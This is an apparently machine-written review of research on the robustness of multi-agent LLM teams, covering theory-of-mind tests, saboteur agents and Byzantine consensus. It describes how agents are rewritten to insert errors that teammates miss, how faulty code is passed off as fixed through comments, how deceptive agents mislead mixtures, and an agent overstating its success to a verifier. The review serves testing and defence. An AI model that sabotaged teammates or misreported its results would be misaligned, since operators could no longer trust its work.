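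A more direct control changes who witnessed the event and keeps the text nearly the same. Suppose Sally watches through a window while Anne moves the marble. The right answer is now the box, but a model that relies on the familiar story will still answer with the basket. If a curtain covers the window, the right answer is the basket again. A tester should give credit only when the model gets all the versions right, because a fixed answer is right in some of them. The word game likewise changes only the sentences about who knows whom, so a player that always picks "stitches" looks perfect when both players know each other's jobs and fails otherwise.

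Other controls rule out other explanations for a result:

| Possible explanation | Control | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The task is too hard even with all the facts | Give every agent all the private facts | Without this check, 51% of newly generated EnactToM tasks were physically impossible |
| The instructions give away how to coordinate | Remove such hints | A looser check for hints raised success in EnactToM from 26.7% to 43.5% |
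| Keeping any kind of notes helps | Replace notes about others with notes about the agent's own plans | GPT-4o's overall SOTOPIA-TOM score was 0.33 with notes about its own plans and 0.40 with notes about others |

The last comparison suggests that the benefit of tracking other agents doesn't come only from better organisation. GPT-4o shared more of what it should and committed fewer violations with notes about others than with notes about its own plans (2.7% compared with 7.1%), although it was better at asking with notes about its own plans. YS and colleagues ran this control on only one model, which was already old, so the result may not apply to newer ones.

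Even a model that passes every control might not represent other minds as people do. Riemer and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice if the agent adapts well to its partners. That seems right for a company choosing an agent, as long as the tests include unfamiliar partners and situations. Reid and colleagues warn that coordination based on memorised patterns may be fragile, and a test with only familiar situations would not reveal this.

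### Do better scores mean better teamwork?

The clearest evidence of a link comes from Hanabi. Across the 14 models, game scores had a correlation of 0.76 with scores for interpreting hints and 0.58 with scores for predicting a teammate's interpretation (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting hints matters more for collaboration than predicting how a teammate will interpret them. But with only 14 models, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.38 to 0.92 and 0.07 to 0.85, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

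The correlation also doesn't show that theory of mind caused the better play, since a more capable model may do better at everything. There were large exceptions. Llama 3.3 70B had the second-highest score for predicting interpretations but scored only 7.2 out of 100 in the game. Qwen3-8B was about equally good at interpreting hints and scored 22.9.

Experiments that add belief tracking to a team can test cause and effect more directly, and their results are mixed. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had three agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. In some runs, each agent also wrote down what it expected the others to do. This sometimes helped more advanced models coordinate, but weaker ones often made false predictions and coordinated worse. GPT-4o did well with or without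 these predictions. All five models tested, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

In SOTOPIA-TOM, keeping notes on what others knew improved the overall score of all six models. That score measures how well agents handled information, not whether the group made a good decision.

Better theory of mind could even harm a team whose members have conflicting goals. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that agents with stronger theory of mind can behave more strategically. An agent that knows exactly what its partner can't check can use that knowledge to help its partner or to deceive it, like the drone that misled its partner in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

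## Inserting a faulty or hostile agent

A tester can make a team member produce errors by rewriting the agent's role so that it makes mistakes itself, or by leaving the agent intact and corrupting the messages it sends. Huang and colleagues automated both methods in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (first posted in 2024, published in 2025). Most later work on faulty teammates builds on or challenges that study.

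### Rewriting the role or corrupting the messages

AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite an agent's profile. The model works out the agent's task from the original profile and lists errors that the other agents would be unlikely to notice. It then writes a new profile that keeps the agent's normal duties but adds instructions to make those errors. In the book-finding team, the altered worker would still browse the forum but might report titles that people there had only mentioned, not recommended.

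AutoInject intercepts a set share of the agent's messages and uses a language model to replace a set share of their lines or sentences with faulty ones. By default, it alters every message and 20% of the lines in each.

An agent with rewritten instructions is more realistic because it can defend its errors when another agent objects, while an agent whose messages were altered has no reason to defend them. But testers have little control over how many errors an agent with rewritten instructions makes. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 agents to put syntax errors in 20% of their lines of code, the agents put them in 1.56% on average. With a target of 40%, the average was 9.49%, and individual results ranged from 0 to 90.1%.

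Rewritten agents can also drift back to good behaviour. Those running on GPT-3.5 gradually lost track of their faulty role and obeyed colleagues who asked for corrections. McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, found that AutoTransform's profiles were often inconsistent or ambiguous, which made the rate at which models refused the role vary. They instead wrote one malicious profile by hand and gave it to every model. Because an agent may abandon or refuse its faulty role, anyone who rewrites roles should count the errors the agent actually made.

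### Six teams, four tasks

Huang and colleagues placed one faulty agent in each of six teams running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both long superseded. The tasks were 164 short programming problems, 50 maths questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate and 80 pairs of answers from which to pick the better one. The table shows how many points out of 100 the teams lost, averaged over the four tasks.

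| Structure | GPT-3.5, role rewritten | GPT-3.5, messages corrupted | GPT-4o, role rewritten | GPT-4o, messages corrupted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: one agent above others that also talk to each other (MAD, AgentVerse) | 6.4 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Flat: agents write to each other as equals (Camel, SPP) | 10.4 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| Linear: each agent writes only to the next (MetaGPT, Self-collab) | 17.4 | 17.4 | 37.1 | 23.0 | 23.7 |

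The three structures rank in the same order in all four columns and had similar scores in clean runs. However, Self-collab and SPP can only write programs, so on the other three tasks the linear result comes from MetaGPT alone and the flat result from Camel alone. The comparison is therefore partly between particular systems.

Hierarchical teams also lost the least in a check with Llama-3.1-70B, another older model. When a role was rewritten, they lost 9.2 points, flat teams 37.8 and linear teams 61.9. When messages were corrupted, hierarchical teams lost 20.5 points, linear teams 35.1 and flat teams 40.2.

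Programming scores fell most, by an average of 22.6 points, followed by maths (9.9), judging answers (5.4) and translation (4.7). Part of the difference between programming and maths arises because the teams scored higher on programming in clean runs, at about 73 compared with 42 on maths. As a share of those scores, the losses were 31% and 23%. Scoring methods also affect the size of the losses, because a program with one wrong line usually fails its tests, while a translation with one wrong phrase still gets most of its marks.

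A team with one faulty member performed worse than a single non-faulty agent. With GPT-4o, a single agent scored 60.5 on average and a team with no faulty members scored 65.8. The team's average fell to 57.2 when AutoInject corrupted one member's messages and to 50.3 when AutoTransform rewrote one member's role.

The harm also depended on which agents were faulty. In a 50-question maths test with AgentVerse, the team got seven questions right (14%) when the solver and critic were rewritten, and one (2%) when the solver and planner were rewritten.

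### How many errors, and which

Because AutoInject controls the dose, Huang and colleagues could vary how many messages were faulty and how faulty each was. They did this with GPT-3.5 on the programming tasks, where the six teams averaged 64.7% without faults. (For the 39.1 in the table, the study misprints the average as 48.44, but its six team scores give the lower figure.)

| Share of messages altered | 20% of lines altered | 40% of lines altered | 60% of lines altered |
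|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60.6 | 53.1 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 52.9 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 60% | 47.5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 100% | 39.1 | 29.9 | 22.8 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the number of faulty messages matters more than the number of errors in each, but the table supports this only in part. Altering 40% of the lines in 20% of the messages gives almost the same score (53.1) as altering 20% of the lines in 40% of the messages (52.9). Both corrupt 8% of all lines. A clear difference appears only at 12% of all lines, where the scores are 53.8 and 47.5.

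The paper's explanation for that difference is reasonable. A message full of errors looks wrong, so the other agents ask for a new one. This works if the new message is likely to be correct. When AutoInject alters every message, the corrections contain errors too, which probably explains why the scores in the bottom row keep falling.

Semantic errors, which leave code that runs but does the wrong thing, did more harm than syntactic errors, which break the rules of the language. The average score was 39.1% with semantic errors and 47.8% with syntactic ones. Much of this gap comes from Self-collab, which runs its code through a compiler. It scored 75.6% with syntactic errors, almost as high as in clean runs, and 40.9% with semantic ones. SPP and AgentVerse did worse with syntactic errors than with semantic ones.

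Agents also trusted the code's comments. In one case, an agent pointed out a bug, and the faulty agent sent back the same line, marked as fixed in a comment. The agent that had reported the bug then approved the code. All six teams were vulnerable to this trick, which suggests that a reviewer should run the code or read it without the comments.

### When errors improve the result

Corrupting messages sometimes raised the score, by up to 12.1% for MAD, a debate team, on a task that involved judging answers. Huang and colleagues give two reasons. First, an obvious error can make other agents recheck the whole message. In one example, an agent had written a faulty function for the Fibonacci numbers, and AutoInject added a second error. Another agent spotted the added error and asked for a correction, and the revision fixed both errors. Second, when copies of one model debate and start repeating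 themselves, an odd claim can break the repetition.

Chance probably explains some of the other gains. If errors had no effect on a task, about half of the scores would still rise. AutoInject raised the score in eight of the 16 combinations of team and model on translation and judging answers, where errors did little harm on average, but in only two of 20 on programming and maths.

McAllister and colleagues found another explanation for gains from sabotage. A team running on the small Gemma 3 4B model solved 30.5% of programming tasks in clean runs and 40.2% with a saboteur. But with simpler prompts, the same model solved 62.8% in clean runs. It had handled the original prompts poorly, and the saboteur's more detailed instructions may have kept it focused on the code. A gain from sabotage is therefore a reason to check the clean runs for problems first.

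A real benefit is plausible when the error is easy to see, the original work already contained mistakes, and someone can ask for a revision. A saboteur that hides its errors meets at most the second of these conditions. This fits the results for AutoTransform, which is designed to be stealthy and raised the score in only one of 36 combinations.

### Challengers, inspectors and fixers

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies. The "Challenger" is an addition to every agent's profile that allows it to question what it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects errors before passing it on. These are the results for Self-collab on the programming tasks with GPT-3.5:

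| | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Role rewritten | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Messages corrupted | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

The study's best-known figure, a recovery of up to 96.4% of the loss, comes from one cell of this table: (75.0 − 43.3) ÷ (76.2 − 43.3) = 96.4%. With corrupted messages, the same team recovered 93.2%.

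McAllister and colleagues repeated the idea in June 2026 with newer models. They used a version of MetaGPT in which every agent ran on the same model. In the original set-up, the last agent wrote a quality report that no other agent acted on, so the engineer's code became the final answer. They added a "Fixer" that reads the report and can change the code. They made the engineer the saboteur and instructed it to insert subtle bugs.

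| Model | Sound engineer, no Fixer | Saboteur, no Fixer | Saboteur with Fixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 84.1% | 81.7% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.5% | 70.7% | 92.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 97.6% | 43.9% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.1% | 56.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.1% | 60.4% | 81.1% |

Without a Fixer, the largest Qwen model did by far the most damage. The 4B model could already program well but was poor at sabotage. The larger models could carry out the malicious instruction and could also repair the result when they played the Fixer. McAllister and colleagues conclude that linear teams are fragile mainly because they lack a final correction step. Huang's own results for Self-collab, also a linear team, support this conclusion.

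These programming problems are short, and a sound team of Qwen 27B agents solves nearly all of them, so the Fixer may sometimes have written a correct function from scratch without understanding the sabotage. Rewriting code from scratch would be much harder in a large software project. The saboteur also never adapted to the Fixer, and none of the models had more than 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use.

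### TAMAS, a benchmark with hostile members

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests agent teams in five settings outside programming: news, education, finance, healthcare and law. Each setting has a team of four agents with their own tools, such as one that posts an article online. The benchmark has 300 attack cases and 100 harmless tasks. Half of the attack cases involve hostile team members. In the others, the attacker hides malicious instructions in the user's request or a tool's output, or falsely claims that the request comes from someone in authority.

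The team ran on ten models, from GPT-4 to Qwen3-32B. Newer models have replaced all of them. The table gives the hostile members' average success rate in three configurations of AutoGen, a program for building teams of agents. In Magentic-One the agents have a leader, in Round Robin they take turns, and in Swarm they choose who goes next.

| Hostile members | What counts as success | Magentic-One | Round Robin | Swarm |
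|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent that returns false or senseless output | Misleading output or a failed task | 43.6% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Two agents that contradict each other | Harmful output or a failed task | 9.8% | 23.2% | 14.4% |
| Two agents that work together towards a harmful act | Both use their harmful tool | 4.2% | 13.0% | 2.8% |

The rate for a single disruptive agent ranged from 20% to 70% across models, and having a leader made little difference. The rates for colluding agents were low, but the attack counts only if both agents carry out their part. At least one did so in 10–48% of cases, depending on the model and configuration.

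The attack success rates for the disruptive agent may be too high. Kavathekar and colleagues count a failed task as a success for the attacker, but they did not run the same tasks without the disruptive agent. The teams often failed even when there was no attack. On the harmless tasks, teams of GPT-4o agents made 79% of the necessary tool calls in Magentic-One, 49% in Round Robin and 44% in Swarm, so some of the tasks that failed with a hostile member would probably have failed anyway. The judge model was also less reliable on these attacks than on the simpler ones. Measured against human labels, it scored 80% for disruptive agents and 75% for contradictory ones.

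Kavathekar and colleagues also tested an agent that used only persuasion to try to get the other agents to do harm. It failed in every setting with every model. But other experiments show that agents can be persuaded to give up a correct answer.

### One deceiver among several models

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tests a mixture of agents, a system that combines answers from several models. Three models answer a question, three more read those answers and write their own, and a final model produces the reply. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 questions on which a judge model compares each reply with one from GPT-4, Llama-3.1-70B won 38.1% of comparisons by itself and 49.2% as the final model in a mixture. When one of the six other models argued for wrong conclusions, the rate fell to 37.9%, slightly below what Llama-3.1-70B achieved by itself.

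The loss was greater in a reading test where each agent saw only part of a story and the final model saw none of it. One deceptive agent cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. The final model had no way to check what it read, so this is close to a worst case.

Discarding the deceiver's answer raised accuracy by 15 to 45 percentage points, even though it also meant losing the part of the story the deceiver held. Wolf and colleagues therefore tried a filter that sorts the last three answers into two groups by similarity and drops the smaller group. It restored the AlpacaEval result to 50.2% and accuracy on the reading test to 82%. Like many methods for reaching agreement among faulty agents, the filter relies on an honest majority. If two of the three answers came from deceivers who agreed, it would drop the honest one.

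These models are old, but the weakness persists. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, from November 2026, tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex as their makers supply them. It counts a "harmful revision" when an agent answers correctly by itself but switches to a false answer after reading a forged record of another agent's work. Both products use helper agents, and the attacker needed only to place a file where one of them would read it. The study concludes that a team is only as safe as its weakest agent, and attributes the problem mainly to weakness in the model, although the route by which the false record arrived also contributed.

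A weak agent sets the limit on a team's performance when no other agent checks what it passes on, but this is not a general rule. McAllister's teams kept almost all of their performance with a saboteur among them, because a later agent could repair the saboteur's work.

Open discussion can also weaken an attack. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams rank 15 items by their usefulness after a shipwreck or a crash on the moon. They gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the group. The final rankings were barely worse, probably because the other members averaged its view with their own. These teams ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so newer models may behave differently.

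### Incompetence and malice

A false title does the same harm whether the worker was careless or lying, so a single test can measure what happens after the error. But carelessness and sabotage produce different errors. If the verifier misses one false title in 20, a careless worker will occasionally get an error past it, while a saboteur that learns which errors pass can send only those.

Wolf and colleagues compared the two directly in a version of the reading test where the agents saw the whole story. A "promoter" received a wrong answer as if it were right and argued for it in good faith. An "opposer" argued for the same wrong answer, attacked the right one and could make up its evidence. With Llama-3.1-70B as the final model, accuracy was as follows:

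| Faulty agents out of six | Mistaken in good faith | Deliberately deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| One | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| Three | 78.6% | 39.2% |
| Six | 27.2% | 8.2% |

One honest mistake hardly mattered, while one deceiver cost almost ten points. A tester who simulated only incompetence would have called this team robust.

Malicious agents also do more damage as models improve. A rewritten role did slightly less damage than corrupted messages with GPT-3.5 (11.4 points compared with 12.1), but much more with GPT-4o (18.2 compared with 11.3). In Wolf's mixtures, a deceiver running on the largest Llama model did more harm than one on the smallest. Testers therefore need to repeat sabotage tests with each new model, including the strongest one an attacker could plausibly use. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) points out that a single compromised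 member is a realistic threat wherever a team takes in output from outside models or tools.

Some bad behaviour falls between error and attack. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes an agent that nobody has compromised but that overstates its success to the verifier because admitting failure would lower its own score. The paper proposes this as a threat to plan for and reports no measurements. AutoTransform and AutoInject would not reproduce this behaviour because it comes from the agent's incentive, but the tests for conflicting goals come closer.

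A test for incompetence usually needs only a controlled error rate and an average over many runs. A test for malice should look for the worst case, with an attacker that knows about the team's checks and can choose when to act. Few tests do this. TAMAS calls its disruptive agent "Byzantine", but that agent doesn't try to be subtle. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions or lie dormant until triggered.

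### The price of suspicion

Most agents work correctly most of the time, so a remedy's effect on teams with no faulty agent also matters. In Huang's runs with such teams, the Challenger lowered Self-collab's score from 76.2% to 74.6%, or about three tasks in 164. With McAllister's Fixer, the larger Gemma teams lost one task and the largest Qwen team lost none. Differences this small could be noise, but an Inspector also adds a model call for every message it reads.

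A remedy that slightly lowers scores in clean runs is worth using only if agents are faulty often enough. If it loses *c* points in clean runs and gains *g* points in faulted ones, it raises the average score when the share of faulted runs exceeds *c* ÷ (*c* + *g*). That threshold is 1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 27.4), or about 6%, for the Challenger with a rewritten role, and about 3% for the Fixer with Gemma 3 27B. A company whose agents go wrong in one run in a hundred might do better without either, unless the rare failures are very expensive.

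When answers are hard to check, a team that discounts unusual views may discount its best member. This risk seems smaller in programming, where a good reviewer can tell whether code is right. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the expert's reasoning for the shipwreck task and told the others who the expert was. The team's ranking still had 58.6% more error than the expert's own. Teams did better when members deferred to the expert and worse when they proposed compromises. Averaging members' views probably protected the teams from a saboteur, but it also diluted the expert's influence. Wolf's filter carries a similar risk, since an honest agent may give an unusual answer because it alone has read the relevant page.

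Kavathekar and colleagues try to capture this trade-off in one number, the harmonic mean of a safety score and the share of necessary tool calls a team makes on harmless tasks:

effective robustness = 2 × safety × usefulness ÷ (safety + usefulness)

A team that refuses everything rightly scores zero. Teams running on Llama-3.1-8B in a second program, CrewAI, scored highest, at 80.7, largely because they refused so often. They still made 72% of the necessary calls on harmless tasks, compared with 85% for GPT-4o in the same configuration. A hospital might accept that loss more readily than a newsroom on a deadline, so the two scores are more useful separately.

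Checks can also introduce errors. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe a filter that cleans up a message before it reaches a database and removes a detail that seems unimportant. The database then returns the wrong records, even though every agent in the team is working correctly.

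## Reaching agreement when some agents are faulty

Some teams have to settle on one answer, plan or number before any member can act. A faulty agent can harm such a team by keeping the others from agreeing, even if it corrupts no one's work. In the early 1980s, computer scientists worked out how many faulty computers a group can tolerate and still reach agreement. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that those earlier results apply only partly to language models.

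### The Byzantine generals

Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), presented the problem as a story. An army surrounds a city, and a commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Some of the generals are traitors, possibly including the commander. The generals need a procedure that meets two conditions whatever the traitors do:

- All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
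- If the commander is loyal, they follow the order he sent.

The generals communicate by unsigned messages. Each message arrives intact and its recipient knows who sent it, but a traitor can tell different generals different things, and nobody can prove what someone else said. Under these rules, *n* generals can tolerate *f* traitors only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1, so it takes four generals to tolerate one traitor and seven to tolerate two.

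Three generals can't tolerate even one. Suppose lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, but lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". There are two possible explanations:

| Traitor | What the commander sent | What lieutenant 1 has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | "Attack" to both lieutenants | Attack, because the commander is loyal |
| The commander | "Attack" to lieutenant 1, "retreat" to lieutenant 2 | The same as lieutenant 2 |

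Lieutenant 1 hears the same messages in both cases, so he can't tell the cases apart and has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to. So in the second case, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats. The result extends to larger groups. If six generals could tolerate two traitors, for example, three generals could each play the part of two of the six and so tolerate one traitor, which is impossible.

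Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he knows about. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two true reports out of three. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three reports and make the same choice. Signatures that nobody can forge remove the limit.

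### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish two properties of such a procedure. Safety means that the group never reaches a wrong decision, such as some honest members attacking while others retreat. Liveness means that the group eventually agrees. A procedure needs both, because a group that never decides anything is safe but useless.

*Exact Byzantine Consensus Under Local-Broadcast Model* (Naqvi, Khan and Vaidya, 2018) requires all honest members to choose the same value, and if they all start with the same value, they must choose that one. An agreement is "wrong" only if it breaks one of these rules, so the chosen value doesn't have to be true or sensible.

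The proofs also assume that honest members carry out a fixed algorithm correctly. Language models break this assumption in at least two ways. First, they change their answers. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer a maths problem with 17, 17 and 13. After they read each other's reasoning, the first agent corrects itself and the majority shifts to 13. In the paper's tests, Llama 3.1-8B changed its answers to 64 of 100 general-knowledge questions after such an exchange, while DeepSeek-R1 changed one. Llama's accuracy rose from 43% to 79%, so a rule that locked in the first majority could have made the team more stable but less accurate.

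Second, an agent can follow the procedure perfectly and still approve something harmful. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026), a theoretical paper, describes several agents that review a request to give a software account more power over a live system. All of them answer on time, sign their votes and tell everyone the same thing, yet they approve a change that breaks a security boundary. A team of four can tolerate one arbitrary fault, but if three of the four run on the same model, a single difficult request can produce three faults.

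### A game with nothing at stake

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, March 2026) tested whether language models can agree on a number when it doesn't matter which one they choose. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposes a number to all the others with a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The team succeeds if all honest agents hold the same number at the end and one of them started with it.

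Reaching agreement is easy for ordinary software when no agent is faulty. If every agent announced its starting number and then adopted the lowest number announced, the team would agree in the second round. Under the same conditions, groups of language models succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate also fell as groups got larger, from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Newer models have since replaced both Qwen3 models.

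In half of the runs, the agents were warned that some of the others might be traitors, although none were. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 59.1% of runs with this warning and 75.4% without it, and took about twice as long to agree when warned. With about 150 runs for each version, chance is unlikely to explain the gap in success rates.

Berdoz and colleagues conclude that merely mentioning possible traitors makes agreement harder. But when they left out the warning, they also told the agents that every agent was honest and that they should trust each other. Separating the effects of the warning and the reassurance would require a third set of instructions that doesn't mention honesty.

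The researchers then added one to four faulty agents to a group of eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. The faulty agents were told to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. Even one faulty agent caused the success rate to collapse, and almost all the failures were stalemates that lasted until the deadline. The groups therefore lost liveness (the ability to reach agreement in time) but mostly kept safety, since the honest agents rarely settled on a bad number.

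### How much the rules of the game explain

The classical bound can't explain these failures. The three-generals argument depends on a traitor who tells the two lieutenants different things, but the faulty agents in this game had to send everyone the same message. Naqvi and colleagues point out that, with this restriction, 2*f* + 1 members are enough in a fully connected group. With four faulty members, a group of 12 is smaller than the 13 required by the classical bound but larger than the nine required under the restriction. The lower requirement applies to a simpler choice between two values, with a less demanding definition of a valid result, but it still shows how much faulty agents are weakened when they can't send conflicting messages.

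The rule for stopping made stalemates more likely. The faulty agents' instructions described a vote to continue as usually their best choice. If they always voted that way, the honest agents had little room for disagreement:

| Faulty agents | Total agents | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents who can hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

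With three or four faulty agents, a single honest agent could block the vote to stop the game, even if all eight honest agents already held the same number. Such a run counts as a failure to agree, although it would have counted as a success under a different rule. The stopping rule is a weaker explanation for the collapse with one faulty agent, because the vote could then pass without the support of two of the eight honest agents.

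Contradictory instructions may also have contributed. The agents that received the warning were told in one place that all agents had to propose the same number to win, and in another that only the honest ones did. An agent that followed the first rule would wait for the traitors to agree. The separate voting instructions did state that traitors might never agree, so it isn't clear how many agents were misled.

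A follow-up without voting suggests that the difficulty is real. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) had 15 honest agents exchange numbers for a fixed number of rounds, then checked whether they all held the same one. In classical theory, such a group can still reach agreement with up to seven faulty agents. With only two faulty agents, the agreement rate in seven sets of ten runs ranged from 0% to 80%, depending partly on the settings. The agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and remembered only the previous round, so stronger agents might do better.

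### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

A study from November 2025 seems to contradict all this. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that teams of seven could tolerate six malicious members on maths problems, far beyond the classical limit of two. They also propose a method of voting weighted by confidence:

1. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1.
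2. Each agent adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident than itself.
3. Software picks the answer with the highest average confidence, and the number of supporters decides ties.

A second version doesn't ask the agents how confident they are. A small classifier estimates from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. These are the results on ten maths problems when all seven agents could communicate with each other:

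| Method | Agents' answers correct at first | Agents' answers correct at the end | Team's answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exchange of answers | 62.9% | 81.4% | 90% |
| Stated confidence | 70.0% | 90.0% | 90% |
| Confidence read from internal activity | 14.3% | 100% | 100% |

The six "malicious" agents ran on a weaker model than the honest agent, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of GPT-4o mini. They had the same ordinary instructions as the honest agent, so they weren't trying to do any harm. In the first row, 44 of the 70 answers were right before the agents exchanged any messages. The honest agent gave at most ten of these, so the "malicious" agents got at least 34 of their 60 answers right.

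The last row is more impressive, because only one answer in seven was right at first and the software found it every time. But Zheng and colleagues used only ten problems, which they had chosen to separate the strong model from the weak one. On ten questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill someone in a video game, the team's response was right 80% of the time after an ordinary exchange but only 30% of the time with voting weighted by stated confidence.

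The two studies can both be right because they set different tasks:

| | Number game | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| A good result | Any honest agent's number, as long as all share it | The one correct answer |
| What faulty agents do | Try to prevent agreement | Answer as well as they can |
| How the team decides | Two thirds of agents vote to stop | Software chooses an answer |

An agent that reads a correct solution to a maths problem can check the steps and switch to it, so one good agent can persuade six others. In the number game, no number is better than another, so the agents have no evidence to check and can only guess which number the others will move to. The classical bound applies to problems like the number game, where agents know nothing about the right value except what others tell them. A team solving maths problems can therefore tolerate more faulty agents than the bound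 allows without disproving it.

Confidence-weighted voting also fails if an agent lies about its confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, put four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol in a team with three faulty agents that gave wrong answers and always reported a confidence of 1. The four GPT-5.6 Sol agents solved every problem in a maths competition by themselves, but after confidence-weighted voting they were right only 10% of the time.

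### Trimming the extremes

Another approach ignores what agents claim about themselves and discards extreme values. The best-known version is W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced, which engineers have proposed for uses such as keeping drones in formation. Each agent holds a number and allows for up to *F* faulty neighbours. In every round, it does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' numbers.
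2. Of the numbers above its own, it discards the *F* highest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
3. It does the same with the lowest numbers below its own.
4. It takes a weighted average of its own number and those that remain.

Suppose four honest agents hold 10, 12, 14 and 16, a faulty agent tells everyone 50, and *F* is 1. With equal weights, the first round goes like this:

| Agent's number | Numbers it discards | Numbers it averages | New number |
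|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 13 |
| 12 | 50 and 10 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |
| 14 | 50 and 10 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |
| 16 | 50 and 10 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |

The gap between the highest and lowest honest numbers shrinks from 6 to 1 in a single round. Without trimming, all four agents would have moved to 20.4, higher than any honest agent's number. If the faulty agent had instead sent 50 to the first two agents and 0 to the other two, plain averaging would have moved the first two to 20.4 and the others to 10.4, while trimming would have kept all four between 12 and 14.

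The agents never find out who is faulty, and they discard some honest numbers too. A faulty agent that reports 11 would escape notice, but it could only pull the others towards a number within the honest range. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), W-MSR guarantees that the honest agents converge on a value between their lowest and highest starting numbers, provided that the network has enough links. One sufficient condition is that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with 2*F* + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. The five agents in the example meet this condition because each is linked to all the others. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues, 2022) gives a computer-checked proof that the algorithm is correct.

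### Trimming in teams of language models

Anand and Pappas added a similar rule to their number game. Before the honest agents saw the proposals, software removed the highest and lowest ones, as many from each end as there were faulty agents. In sets of ten runs with two or four faulty agents, agreement rose to 90–100%. It stayed close to 100% even with more faulty agents than the classical limit allows.

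The test favoured trimming because the faulty agents were told to push towards the ends of the range and didn't know about the trimming. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer agent could propose numbers in the middle. Trimming also helped when no agent was faulty. Cutting six numbers from each end raised agreement among 15 honest agents from 60% to 100% in ten runs. Part of the benefit may be that agents agree more easily when they see only two or three similar numbers.

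The proof for W-MSR doesn't cover this set-up, because a language model still chose the next number and could have ignored the ones it saw. If ordinary code also calculated the average, the model would supply only the starting number and the proof would apply. A designer could use this approach to get a team to agree on a budget or a meeting time, but not on a diagnosis or a piece of code, because those can't be averaged.

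Lee and colleagues therefore adapted the rule to written answers in a method called Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1. It discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring neighbours' answers, but only those that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. A faulty agent gains nothing by claiming to be confident, because the recipients do the scoring.

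In the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the strong agents were right 93% of the time with this method and 10% of the time with confidence-weighted voting. However, a plain majority vote would have been right every time, since four of the seven agents started with the correct answer to every problem. The new method is more useful when the honest agents often disagree at first. On 100 maths problems with older OpenAI models, the majority of the honest agents was right 78–79% of the time with the new method and 38–49% of the time with confidence-weighted voting. Seven agents that discuss a problem for six rounds make 91 model calls, compared with seven if each answers once.

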